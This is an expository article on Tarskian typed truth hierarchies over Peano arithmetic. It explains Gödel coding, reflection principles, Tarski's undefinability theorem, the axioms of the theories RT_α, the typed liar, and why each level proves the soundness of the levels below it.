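# Typed Tarskian truth hierarchies and why no level can state its own soundness

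## What do truth, proof and soundness mean for a formal theory?

A typed truth hierarchy is a series of formal theories. Each level adds a new predicate meaning "is a true sentence", which applies only to sentences that contain neither that predicate nor any from a higher level. The idea comes from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who set out a theory of truth for formal languages in a 1933 monograph. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* explains that Tarski's account requires the word "true" for sentences of one language to belong to a second, richer language. Logicians call the first the object language and the second the metalanguage. Truth for the metalanguage's own sentences requires a third language, and so on.

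Logicians have studied these hierarchies closely because each level proves that all the theorems of the levels below it are true, but cannot prove, or even express in its own language, that all its own theorems are true. Both facts depend on a few ideas from mathematical logic, most of them from the 1930s.

### Peano arithmetic and the coding of proofs

A formal theory has a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a string of symbols is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A theory proves a sentence if some finite sequence of such steps ends with that sentence.

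The base theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "First-order" means that its variables stand for numbers, not sets of numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (written x′), addition, multiplication and equality, and for the logical words not, and, or, if, for all (∀) and there is (∃). A formula may have free variables, as "x = y + y" does. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it is either true or false of the natural numbers.

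PA starts from seven elementary axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, which on their own make up a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. To these it adds induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x)

This line is a template, or schema. Every formula φ(x) of the language yields one axiom, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence fits the template is routine. Induction is needed even for simple facts about addition. Q has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, but it does not prove that 0 + x = x for every x. PA proves this by induction, since 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′.

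PA is a theory about numbers, and soundness is a property of theories. Kurt Gödel connected the two by giving each symbol a number and then coding each string of symbols as a single number, for instance by using the symbol numbers as exponents on successive primes. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, the sentence "0 = 0" gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it gets a code as well. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ.

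Because proof-checking is mechanical, arithmetic can express it. For any theory S of the kind described there is an arithmetical formula Prf_S(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in S of the sentence with code y. The provability formula follows at once:

Prov_S(y) means: there is an x such that Prf_S(x, y).

If S proves φ, then PA proves Prov_S(⌜φ⌝), since the proof in S can be verified step by step within PA. But if S does not prove φ, there may be nothing finite to check, and PA may be unable to prove that φ is unprovable in S.

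### Why consistency is not enough

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. For theories containing PA, this is equivalent to not proving 0 = 1. Arithmetic can express this too, by the sentence Con(S), defined as "not Prov_S(⌜0 = 1⌝)". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if S is consistent, contains PA and has a mechanically checkable set of axioms, then S does not prove Con(S).

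The theorem depends on how the formula for provability describes the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the example of a deviant provability formula due to J. Barkley Rosser, which counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof with a smaller code proves the sentence's negation. For a consistent theory, Rosser's formula picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one, but the theory can prove its own "consistency" if the statement of consistency uses Rosser's formula. From here on, Prov_S is the ordinary formula, written directly from the description of the axioms and rules.

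A theory is sound if every sentence it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because it cannot prove the false sentence 0 = 1, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example is PA with the added axiom not-Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent. If this enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA alone would refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, but it is unsound because it proves the false sentence not-Con(PA).

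Solovay (2004) gave this example in *PA is consistent*, replying on a logicians' mailing list to the question of whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. For readers who doubt PA, Solovay added a version that uses Q instead. The whole argument then goes through in primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA and which logicians generally treat as the benchmark for finitary reasoning.

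According to the enlarged theory's extra axiom, some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. For each particular number n, the theory also proves that n does not code such a proof, because this can be checked within PA. No finite proof can combine all these separate results into a contradiction. The structures in which the theory holds contain extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, and one of those elements serves as the code of the supposed proof.

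*The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) points out that the enlarged theory contains PA, so from the supposed inconsistency of PA it also proves its own inconsistency. Adding the true statement that the enlarged theory is consistent therefore produces a contradiction, while adding the false statement that it is inconsistent does not. Knowing that a theory is consistent is thus little help in deciding whether to rely on its theorems.

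### T-sentences and three ways to express soundness

The definition of soundness contains the word "true", and Tarski's work gives a test for any predicate that is supposed to capture it. A T-sentence is an equivalence of the form

T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

with the name of a sentence on the left and the sentence itself on the right. One T-sentence reads: "0 = 0" is true if and only if 0 = 0. In Tarski's general version the right-hand side may be a translation, so that "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. Tarski held that a correct definition of truth for a language must have all of that language's T-sentences as consequences. Each one settles what truth amounts to for a single sentence.

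We cannot drop the truth predicate and write the soundness of S as "for every φ, if Prov_S(φ), then φ", because that formula is ungrammatical. The variables of arithmetic stand for numbers. The φ in Prov_S(φ) can stand for the code of a sentence, but the final φ is in a place where a sentence belongs, which a number cannot fill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about English, that the letter A inside quotation marks is not a variable, so we cannot generalise the T-sentences by writing "for any A, 'A' is true if and only if A".

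One way around the obstacle is to write a separate conditional for each φ instead of a single sentence. The other is to add a predicate T that turns the code of a sentence back into something that can be asserted. Logicians call the results reflection principles.

| Principle for S | Form | How many sentences | Needs a truth predicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reflection | Prov_S(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for each sentence φ | Infinitely many | No |
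| Uniform reflection | ∀x (Prov_S(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x) | Infinitely many | No |
| Global reflection | ∀x (Sent_S(x) ∧ Prov_S(x) → T(x)) | One | Yes |

Sent_S(x) means that x is the code of a sentence in the language of S. The dot over x in the second row means that, for each number x, the sentence S must prove is the one obtained by putting the numeral for x into φ. Uniform reflection means that for all n, if S proves φ(n), then φ(n).

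Local reflection is already stronger than consistency. When φ is 0 = 1, the instance is "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". PA refutes 0 = 1, so Con(S) follows. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S therefore cannot prove every instance of local reflection for itself. Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances it can prove.

Uniform reflection adds the inference from the provability of every instance of a formula to the generalisation. Let φ(x) be "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), and so on. PA also proves, by considering two cases, that it proves every instance. If x is not such a code, PA can verify this by calculation. If x is such a code, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, including φ(x). But PA does not prove ∀x φ(x), because that sentence is Con(PA). Uniform reflection for PA supplies the missing step from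 "PA proves φ(n) for every n" to "φ(n) for every n".

Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, doubts that uniform reflection is a plain statement of soundness, because it builds in an inference from infinitely many premises. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, treat uniform reflection as an approximation to the global principle, made up of infinitely many sentences because no single sentence in the language of arithmetic can express the global principle.

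Global reflection directly states that everything provable in S is true. Given modest assumptions about T, it implies both uniform and local reflection, as *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) notes for the uniform case. Suppose T satisfies the T-sentences for formulas applied to numbers, so that for every n, φ(n) is true if and only if φ(n). If S proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true by global reflection, and φ(n) follows by the T-sentence. This is uniform reflection, and local reflection is the case where φ has no free variable.

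Global reflection expresses soundness only with suitable assumptions about T. If T(x) meant only "x is a sentence", global reflection would hold for every theory, including inconsistent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) calls the global principle the most natural and full expression of soundness, and Łełyk's *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle* (2021) also presents it as the most natural way to express trust in a theory. Halbach replies that this is not much help until T has axioms or a definition. The simplest option would be to define T by a formula already available in arithmetic.

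### Why arithmetic has no truth predicate of its own

In a 1968 passage that Halbach quotes, Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy argued that no single sentence in the language of a formal theory S can express the soundness of S. They based this on a theorem of Tarski's, whose proof relies on the diagonal lemma.

The lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

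D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

So for any property that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has that property. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives in full, feeds a formula its own code. Take the code of any formula with one free variable, and put that very number into the formula in place of the variable. The operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Write sub(x) for the code of the result when one starts from the formula with code x. Now let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x)), let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). By the definition of B, the sentence D amounts to A(sub(k)). But sub(k) is the code of what results from putting k into B(x), and that result is D. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves the equivalence. (The language of PA has no symbol for sub,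 so the official B(x) reads "there is a y that results from x by the operation, and A(y)".)

People often describe D, conveniently but loosely, as a sentence that says of itself that it has the property A. The lemma establishes only that two different sentences are equivalent, not that they have the same meaning.

Tarski's undefinability theorem follows in a few lines. Let S be a consistent theory that contains PA, and suppose its language has a formula True(x) for which S proves every T-sentence:

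1. True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, for every sentence φ in the language of S.
2. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not True(x)". There is a sentence λ such that S proves λ ↔ not True(⌜λ⌝). Informally, λ is the sentence "I am not True".
3. One of the T-sentences in step 1 is the one for λ: True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give λ ↔ not λ, a contradiction.

So no such formula exists. This argument turns the liar paradox into a proof. A close variant shows that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. However, arithmetic does have a formula for truth among sentences without quantifiers and, for each fixed limit on quantifier complexity, a formula for truth among sentences within that limit.

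The proof does not depend on where the formula True(x) came from. If we add a new predicate symbol T to PA and take as axioms the T-sentences for every sentence of the enlarged language, including those that contain T, then the lemma produces a λ containing T and the contradiction returns. Tarski avoided this by keeping the truth predicate out of the language it applies to.

Gödel discovered the undefinability of truth in 1930, before Tarski published it, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory from arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was his first route to incompleteness. The arithmetical formula Prov_PA(x) defines the set of sentences that PA proves, but no arithmetical formula defines the set of true arithmetical sentences, so the two sets differ. If everything PA proves is true, there must then be true arithmetical sentences that PA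 does not prove.

### Adding what is missing, and counting the additions

An obvious response to the second incompleteness theorem is to add the unprovable consistency statement as an axiom. PA together with Con(PA) proves that PA is consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency, so one can add a statement of its consistency as well, and repeat the process. Alan Turing examined sequences of this kind in 1939, in a paper that Halbach quotes. After the theories numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Turing's sequence continues with a theory that pools their theorems, and that theory cannot prove its own consistency either.

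Logicians number such steps with ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers. The first ordinal greater than every finite number is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, eventually ω + ω, and many more. An ordinal that comes immediately after another, such as 5 or ω + 1, is a successor. An ordinal that is neither zero nor a successor, such as ω, is a limit, and there is always another ordinal between a limit and any smaller ordinal. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, a descent from ω must first drop to some finite number n, after which at most n steps remain. Because of this, a construction that covers zero, the passage from each ordinal α to α + 1, and the limits covers every ordinal. At the limit ω, the construction yields Turing's pooled theory.

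Adding these sentences looks harmless because anyone who already accepts PA seems committed to them, at least to some extent. Philosophers call this the implicit commitment thesis. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, argues for a version of it without using a theory of truth. Suppose a person has no mathematical grounds for doubting the axioms of S. A ground for doubting "if S proves φ, then φ" would be a plausible situation in which φ follows from the axioms but fails, and in that situation one of the axioms would also have to fail. So the person has no mathematical grounds for doubting local reflection either. The argument depends on the person recognising the axioms under the description that Prov_S uses, which Brauer states as a condition.

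Walter Dean, whose criticism Brauer answers, objects that some positions in the philosophy of mathematics justify a theory and nothing beyond it. One is that PA marks a natural boundary of arithmetical knowledge, and Brauer concedes that this position defeats the thesis in its most general form. Halbach goes further and suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". Halbach thinks that people who accept PA quickly adopt a notion of truth for its sentences, use it in an informal soundness proof, and then forget that they added it to PA. The theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" adds to the worry, since anyone who accepts it and then grants its consistency has accepted a contradiction.

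Few people who use PA doubt that it is sound, and a reasoner who accepts PA seems bound to accept its soundness. But the language of arithmetic can express this belief only as an infinite list of reflection instances. The single sentence "everything PA proves is true" needs a truth predicate for arithmetic, and Tarski's theorem shows that the language of arithmetic has none. Stating PA's soundness in that form therefore requires a richer language.

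## How is a hierarchy of typed truth predicates built?

In his 1933 monograph, Tarski separated the object language from a richer metalanguage used to talk about it. In a later, more popular account, *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), he traced the liar paradox to "semantically closed" languages, which have names for their own sentences and a word "true" that applies to all of them. Tarski gave up semantically closed languages and kept ordinary logic. The result is a series of languages in which each metalanguage is also the object language of the next.

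To contain the T-sentences, a metalanguage needs a name for each sentence of the object language and a way to assert it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, the metalanguage therefore contains a copy of every object-language sentence. The formal hierarchy over PA is simpler because each language contains the previous one, so a sentence can serve as its own copy.

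Tarski wanted to define truth, which requires a metalanguage with strong resources, such as set theory. The theories described here instead add "true" as an undefined predicate and give axioms for it. Schindler (2015), in *Type-free Truth*, calls Tarski's truth predicates "typed" because they provably apply only to sentences of the object language.

Logicians also call the hierarchy "ramified", a word that comes from Bertrand Russell's theory of types. Russell first separated objects, predicates of objects, predicates of those predicates, and so on into types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory*, Leon Chwistek and Frank Ramsey recognised that this division seems enough to block Russell's own paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. To block paradoxes about truth and meaning, such as the liar, Russell also ramified the types, splitting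 each into orders so that a definition that generalises over everything of one order yields something of a higher order. Alonzo Church compared Russell's treatment of the liar with Tarski's in 1976. Giaretta (2014) reworks Church's version and then removes the type distinctions from it. Some basic principles about meaning and truth then need restricting, and one way of restricting them leads to Tarski's approach.

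### The languages and the theories

Three definitions determine the hierarchy. The index α may be any finite number or, given a computable way to name ordinals by numbers, a transfinite ordinal.

- **L_α** is the language of arithmetic together with the predicate symbols T_β for every β below α.
- **T_α** is the truth predicate for the sentences of L_α. The symbol T_α belongs to L_(α+1) and not to L_α.
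- **RT_α** is the theory in the language L_α that has the axioms of PA, induction for every formula of L_α, and the truth axioms listed below for every T_β with β below α.

L_0 is the language of arithmetic and RT_0 is PA. L_1 adds T_0, the truth predicate for arithmetic, and RT_1 is the theory of compositional truth, CT, with full induction. L_2 adds T_1, which applies to arithmetical sentences and to sentences about arithmetical truth. The language of RT_α lacks the symbol T_α, so the axioms for T_α first appear in RT_(α+1).

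Authors number the levels differently, usually by one. Beklemishev (2022), in *Conservativity spectra and generalized Ignatiev model*, uses T_α exactly as above. Hayashi and Leigh (2025), in *Tarskian Theories of Krivine's Classical Realisability*, write RT_{<γ} for RT_γ, so that the subscript shows which predicates are present. Weaver (2022), in *Hierarchies of Tarskian Truth Predicates*, names each theory after the highest truth predicate in it, which means that Weaver's S_a, built over PA, corresponds to RT_(a+1). *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025) starts counting the predicates at 1, so its P_(n+1) is T_n, while its theory CT^n[PA] is RT_n. It also mentions RT^{<n+1} as another name for that theory, where the convention of Hayashi and Leigh would give RT_{<n}. The theory with exactly two truth predicates is a convenient test case:

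| Source | First truth predicate | Theory with two truth predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions above | T_0 | RT_2 |
| Hayashi and Leigh | T_0 | RT_{<2} |
| Weaver | T_0 | S_1 |
| *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* | P_1 | CT^2[PA] |

### The axioms for T_α

A closed term is an expression without variables that names a number, such as 0′ + 0″. Write val(t) for the number that t names, and Sent_α(x) for "x is the code of a sentence of L_α". The axioms for T_α are:

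1. **Equations.** For all closed terms s and t: T_α(⌜s = t⌝) ↔ val(s) = val(t).
2. **Negation.** For every sentence φ of L_α: T_α(⌜not φ⌝) ↔ not T_α(⌜φ⌝).
3. **Conjunction.** For all sentences φ and ψ of L_α: T_α(⌜φ ∧ ψ⌝) ↔ T_α(⌜φ⌝) ∧ T_α(⌜ψ⌝).
4. **Generality.** For every formula φ(v) of L_α with at most v free: T_α(⌜∀v φ(v)⌝) ↔ ∀x T_α(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝).
5. **Lower levels, one at a time.** For each β below α there is an axiom: for every closed term t, T_α(⌜T_β(t)⌝) ↔ T_β(val(t)).
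6. **Lower levels, all at once.** For all β below α and every closed term t: T_α(⌜T_β(t)⌝) ↔ Sent_β(val(t)) ∧ T_α(val(t)).
7. **Range.** For every x: T_α(x) → Sent_α(x).

Axiom 1 covers the simplest sentences, whose truth can be calculated. Axioms 2 to 4 determine the truth of a compound sentence from the truth of simpler ones. "Or", "if" and "there is" need no axioms of their own if we treat them as abbreviations built from "not", "and" and "for all". Axiom 4 relies on every number having a numeral. In set theory most objects have no name, so the corresponding axiom needs a relation between formulas and objects instead of a one-place truth predicate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

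These clauses and axiom 5 together yield the T-sentence for each sentence of L_α. The derivation works inwards one symbol at a time. For example, the sentence "not T_0(⌜0 = 1⌝)" belongs to L_1. By axiom 2, T_1 holds of it if and only if T_1 does not hold of "T_0(⌜0 = 1⌝)". By axiom 5, T_1 does not hold of "T_0(⌜0 = 1⌝)" if and only if not T_0(⌜0 = 1⌝), which is the original sentence.

Tarski already saw that the T-sentences, though shorter to use as axioms, are too weak. They do not imply that, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true. Weaver explains why for a similar claim, that a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are. A proof can use only finitely many T-sentences, while the claim concerns infinitely many sentences. Axioms 2 to 4 avoid the problem because each is a single sentence that quantifies over the codes of all the sentences of L_α. *Reflection algebras and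 conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (Beklemishev and Pakhomov, 2019) shows that if we split the clauses for "not", "and" and "for all" into separate axioms, one for each choice of formulas, the result is no stronger than the T-sentences for formulas applied to numbers.

Induction for formulas that contain truth predicates similarly lets us prove general claims. By axiom 2, putting two, four or six negation signs in front of a sentence doesn't change whether it is true. To prove this for every even number, we need induction on a formula that contains T_α. Without it, the general claim can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nonstandard structures that satisfy the other axioms for arithmetical truth, but in which a false equation preceded by a certain infinite "even number" of negation signs counts as true.

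Axioms 5 and 6 make the levels agree. Both concern a sentence of the form "T_β(t)", which ascribes truth at a lower level. Axiom 5 treats T_β as one more predicate of the object language: the ascription is true at level α if and only if it holds. Axiom 6 removes the lower predicate while staying inside T_α. When t names a sentence of L_β, the ascription is true at level α if and only if the sentence itself is true at level α. Since the left-hand sides of the two axioms are the same, their right-hand sides are equivalent, so for every x

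T_β(x) ↔ Sent_β(x) ∧ T_α(x).

T_β is T_α restricted to the sentences of L_β. A sentence true at one level stays true at all higher levels.

With only finitely many levels, axiom 6 is redundant. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* omits it and derives the agreement between any two levels by induction on the complexity of formulas. When there are infinitely many levels below α, axiom 5 has infinitely many instances, and no finite proof can combine them into a claim about every β below α. Axiom 6 expresses that claim in a single sentence. Weaver's counterpart is a single axiom by which T_a holds of "A if and only if T_b(⌜A⌝)" for all b below a and every A in L_b.

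Under the range axiom, T_α holds only of sentences of L_α. Beklemishev includes such an axiom, but Hayashi and Leigh do not, and they state the agreement clauses only for sentences of the appropriate level. Their axioms therefore leave open how a truth predicate behaves outside its object language, which matters for the liar.

### Assigning levels to sentences

The lowest language to which a sentence belongs depends only on the highest truth predicate that occurs in it.

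| Sentence | Lowest language | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | L_0 | Yes |
| ∀x (Sent_0(x) ∧ Prov_PA(x) → T_0(x)) | L_1 | Yes |
| T_1(⌜T_0(⌜0 = 1⌝)⌝) | L_2 | No |
| T_3(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) | L_4 | Yes |
| T_0(⌜T_0(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝) | L_1 | No |

The second sentence is global reflection for PA. It needs only one truth predicate because it concerns only arithmetical sentences. The third fails because, by axiom 5, it is equivalent to T_0(⌜0 = 1⌝), which axiom 1 reduces to 0 = 1. The fourth ascribes truth to a sentence of arithmetic, but it is in L_4 because no lower language contains the symbol T_3. By the agreement axioms, it is equivalent to T_0(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝), so T_0 would have been enough.

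The last sentence belongs to L_1 because of its outer T_0. The inner T_0 is not part of the sentence, since corner quotes abbreviate a numeral. That numeral denotes the code of "T_0(⌜0 = 0⌝)", which holds but is not a sentence of arithmetic. By the range axiom, T_0 does not apply to it, so the whole sentence is false. To call "T_0(⌜0 = 0⌝)" true, we have to use T_1 or a higher predicate.

### What happens to the liar

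We can still build a liar sentence with any of these predicates, because the diagonal lemma works for formulas that contain T_n just as it does for formulas of arithmetic. The argument is as follows.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence λ_n such that λ_n ↔ not T_n(⌜λ_n⌝).
2. The symbol T_n occurs in λ_n. So λ_n is a sentence of L_(n+1) and not of L_n, which PA can verify by examining its code.
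3. By the range axiom, it follows that not T_n(⌜λ_n⌝).
4. Steps 1 and 3 give λ_n. This is a proof of λ_n in RT_(n+1).
5. RT_(n+2) also contains the axioms for T_(n+1), and these yield the T-sentence T_(n+1)(⌜λ_n⌝) ↔ λ_n. So RT_(n+2) proves T_(n+1)(⌜λ_n⌝).

The typed liar λ_n is therefore an ordinary true sentence. Informally, it reads "I am not a true sentence of L_n", which is correct because λ_n is not a sentence of L_n. The contradiction in Tarski's undefinability theorem required the T-sentence T_n(⌜λ_n⌝) ↔ λ_n, but the hierarchy supplies T-sentences for T_n only for sentences of L_n.

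The negation of λ_n also contains T_n, so T_n does not hold of it either. This does not conflict with axiom 2, which covers only sentences of L_n. Step 3 requires the range axiom. The axioms of Hayashi and Leigh do not settle whether T_n holds of the code of λ_n, so they neither prove nor refute the typed liar.

Moving up a level settles λ_n but also allows a new liar sentence, λ_(n+1), built with T_(n+1). By the same argument, λ_(n+1) is outside the range of T_(n+1) and true under T_(n+2).

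### One predicate per level, or one predicate for all

In this notation, the index β is part of the symbol T_β, so "for all β, T_β(x)" is not a formula, just as we cannot generalise over the letter P in "P(x)". We can quantify over β inside corner quotes, because the code of "T_β(t)" is a number computable from β and t, and we can quantify over numbers. Axiom 6 can therefore cover all the lower levels in one sentence, while axiom 5 has to be a separate axiom for each β because T_β also appears outside the quotes. Weaver uses the same device in longer proofs, applying a higher truth predicate to the codes of a family of formulas in order to quantify over levels, since the quantifier cannot go in front of the formulas themselves.

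The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative that uses a single two-place predicate T(β, x), read as "x is true at level β". The level is an ordinary argument, so we can quantify over it without using codes. We can then write "For every β below γ, everything that RT_β proves is true at level β" as one formula.

The drawback is that we can no longer tell a sentence's level from its symbols. When β is a variable, T(β, x) could concern any level, so L_α must admit the predicate only with an explicit bound, as in "β < α ∧ T(β, x)". Sentences that generalise over all the levels then belong to none of them. Suppose the levels are the finite ones, and let μ be a liar sentence equivalent to "for every n, μ is not true at level n". No L_n contains μ, because μ quantifies over every finite level. By the range axiom, μ is then not true at any finite level, so μ holds. Calling μ true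 would require a further level above all the finite ones. This cannot happen when each level has its own symbol, because a sentence contains only finitely many truth predicates, and if their indices are all finite, some L_n contains the sentence.

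## Why can each level prove that the levels below it are sound?

Informally, the usual argument for a theory's soundness is that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so anything proved from them in finitely many steps is also true. Each level of the hierarchy has truth axioms for the language of the level below. Together with induction, these are enough to turn the argument into a formal proof.

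### The soundness proof for Peano arithmetic

CT, the first level above PA, proves that everything provable in PA is true, which is called global reflection for PA. The proof is simplest if every line of a PA proof is a sentence and the only rule is modus ponens, which infers ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". First-order logic can be set up this way if its logical axioms cover all reasoning about quantifiers.

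Seven axioms of PA, those of Robinson arithmetic, are individual sentences. CT proves each of them and also its T-sentence, so it proves that each is true. There are infinitely many induction axioms, so we need a single argument that covers them all. Take any arithmetical formula φ(v) with only v free, and suppose that both premises of its induction axiom are true:

T_0(⌜φ(0)⌝) and T_0(⌜∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′))⌝)

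The second premise means, by the truth axioms for "for all" and the connectives, that whenever φ is true of one numeral, it is true of the next. So the formula T_0(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) holds for 0 and passes from each number to its successor. CT has induction for formulas containing T_0, so T_0(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) holds for every x. The axiom for "for all" then gives T_0(⌜∀x φ(x)⌝). The argument uses φ only through its code, which is a number, so one induction axiom of CT shows that all these induction axioms of PA are true. If φ has further free variables, its induction axiom begins with a string of universal quantifiers. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (Wcisło and Łełyk, 2017) handles such axioms by another induction, on the length of the string.

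Logical axioms about "not", "and" and "if" are true because of the truth axioms for these words. Axioms of the form "if ∀v φ(v), then φ(t)" take more work. If ∀v φ(v) is true, then φ is true of every numeral, but t may be a longer term such as 0′ + 0″. We must show that φ(0′ + 0″) is true if and only if φ(0‴) is, and in general that replacing a term with another of the same value doesn't change whether a sentence is true. This again needs induction on a formula that contains T_0, this time on the complexity of φ.

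Modus ponens preserves truth. The sentence "if φ then ψ" abbreviates "not (φ and not ψ)", so by the axioms for negation and conjunction it is true only if φ is not true or ψ is true. So if "if φ then ψ" and φ are both true, ψ is true.

We can show by induction on n that the first n lines of any proof in PA are true, because each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by modus ponens. The last line is therefore true, which proves global reflection.

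The consistency of PA, Con(PA), follows much as it does from local reflection. The truth axiom for equations implies that T_0 does not hold of ⌜0 = 1⌝, so by global reflection PA does not prove 0 = 1.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this sentence, so CT proves something new about numbers as well as about truth.

PA can carry out a restricted version of the argument by itself, using arithmetic's truth formulas for sentences of limited complexity. For each fixed limit, PA can prove that no proof whose lines all stay within the limit ends in 0 = 1. But each limit needs its own truth formula, so PA cannot combine these results into Con(PA).

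### From one level to the next

To show that RT_(α+1) proves the soundness of RT_α, we replace PA by RT_α and T_0 by T_α. Most of the proof stays the same. RT_(α+1) has induction for formulas that contain T_α, so it proves that the induction axioms for L_α are true. Modus ponens preserves truth for the same reason as before. But RT_α also has truth axioms for each T_β with β below α. To show that T_α holds of those too, we need the axioms that make the levels agree.

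When α = 1, the axioms of RT_1 include the negation axiom for T_0: for every arithmetical sentence φ, T_0 holds of ¬φ if and only if T_0 does not hold of φ. The truth axioms for T_1 reduce the truth of this axiom to the truth of its simplest parts, which have the form T_0(t). By the first agreement axiom, T_1(⌜T_0(t)⌝) ↔ T_0(val(t)), so T_1 holds of the negation axiom if and only if the negation axiom itself holds. It does hold, because it is also an axiom of RT_2.

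This method deals with one truth axiom at a time, which is enough when there are finitely many. RT_ω, however, has truth axioms for T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on. RT_(ω+1) can prove of each one separately that it is true, but the soundness proof needs the single claim that all of them are. Here we use the second agreement axiom, which covers every β below α at once:

T_α(⌜T_β(t)⌝) ↔ Sent_β(val(t)) ∧ T_α(val(t))

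With this axiom, the negation axiom for T_β is true under T_α if, for every sentence φ of L_β, T_α holds of "not φ" exactly when it does not hold of φ. This is a special case of the negation axiom for T_α. Because T_β now occurs only inside corner quotes, the conclusion covers the negation axioms for all lower levels together. The other truth axioms for T_β reduce to those for T_α in the same way. The range axiom for T_β becomes the trivial claim that a true sentence of L_β is a sentence of L_β.

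RT_(α+1) therefore proves that every theorem of RT_α is true. It proves the same for each earlier RT_β, because every axiom of RT_β is also an axiom of RT_α. A limit level such as RT_ω contains RT_(n+1) for every finite n, so it proves that each RT_n is sound.

Weaver reaches the same result more directly by assuming two axioms, that every axiom of the base theory is true and that the inference rules preserve truth. Over PA, both are redundant because the proof above derives them. Other base theories may need the first. If a theory has infinitely many axioms that follow no common pattern, the truth axioms and induction may prove each one true individually without proving the single statement that all of them are true.

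### What remains without induction

The proof used induction for formulas containing the truth predicate twice, first for the axioms and then for the lines of a proof. We can see how much this induction contributes by considering the proof's ingredients separately. An addition to PA is conservative if it proves no new sentences in the language of arithmetic.

Suppose we keep full induction but replace the truth axioms with the T-sentences for arithmetical sentences. The result is conservative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Any given proof uses only finitely many T-sentences, say those for φ_1, …, φ_n. Throughout the proof, replace T(x) with the arithmetical formula

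(x = ⌜φ_1⌝ ∧ φ_1) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜φ_n⌝ ∧ φ_n)

The T-sentences in the proof then become theorems of PA, and the induction axioms become ordinary induction axioms of PA. If the conclusion does not contain T, the replacement leaves it unchanged, so PA proves it too.

Alternatively, we can keep the truth axioms of CT and allow induction only for arithmetical formulas. This theory, CT⁻, is also conservative over PA. Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved the central result in 1981. They showed that one can add a predicate obeying the truth axioms to any countable, recursively saturated structure that satisfies PA and contains nonstandard numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones. A structure is recursively saturated if, whenever each finite part of a mechanically checkable list of conditions is met by some element, a single element meets the whole list.

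Conservativity then follows. If PA does not prove a sentence σ, some structure satisfies PA and "not σ". The same arithmetical sentences are true in some countable, recursively saturated structure, to which we can add a truth predicate. So CT⁻ does not prove σ either. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (Łełyk and Wcisło, 2020) also cites a converse by Lachlan: a nonstandard structure must be recursively saturated to have such a predicate. CT⁻ therefore rules out some structures that satisfy PA, although it proves no new arithmetical sentences.

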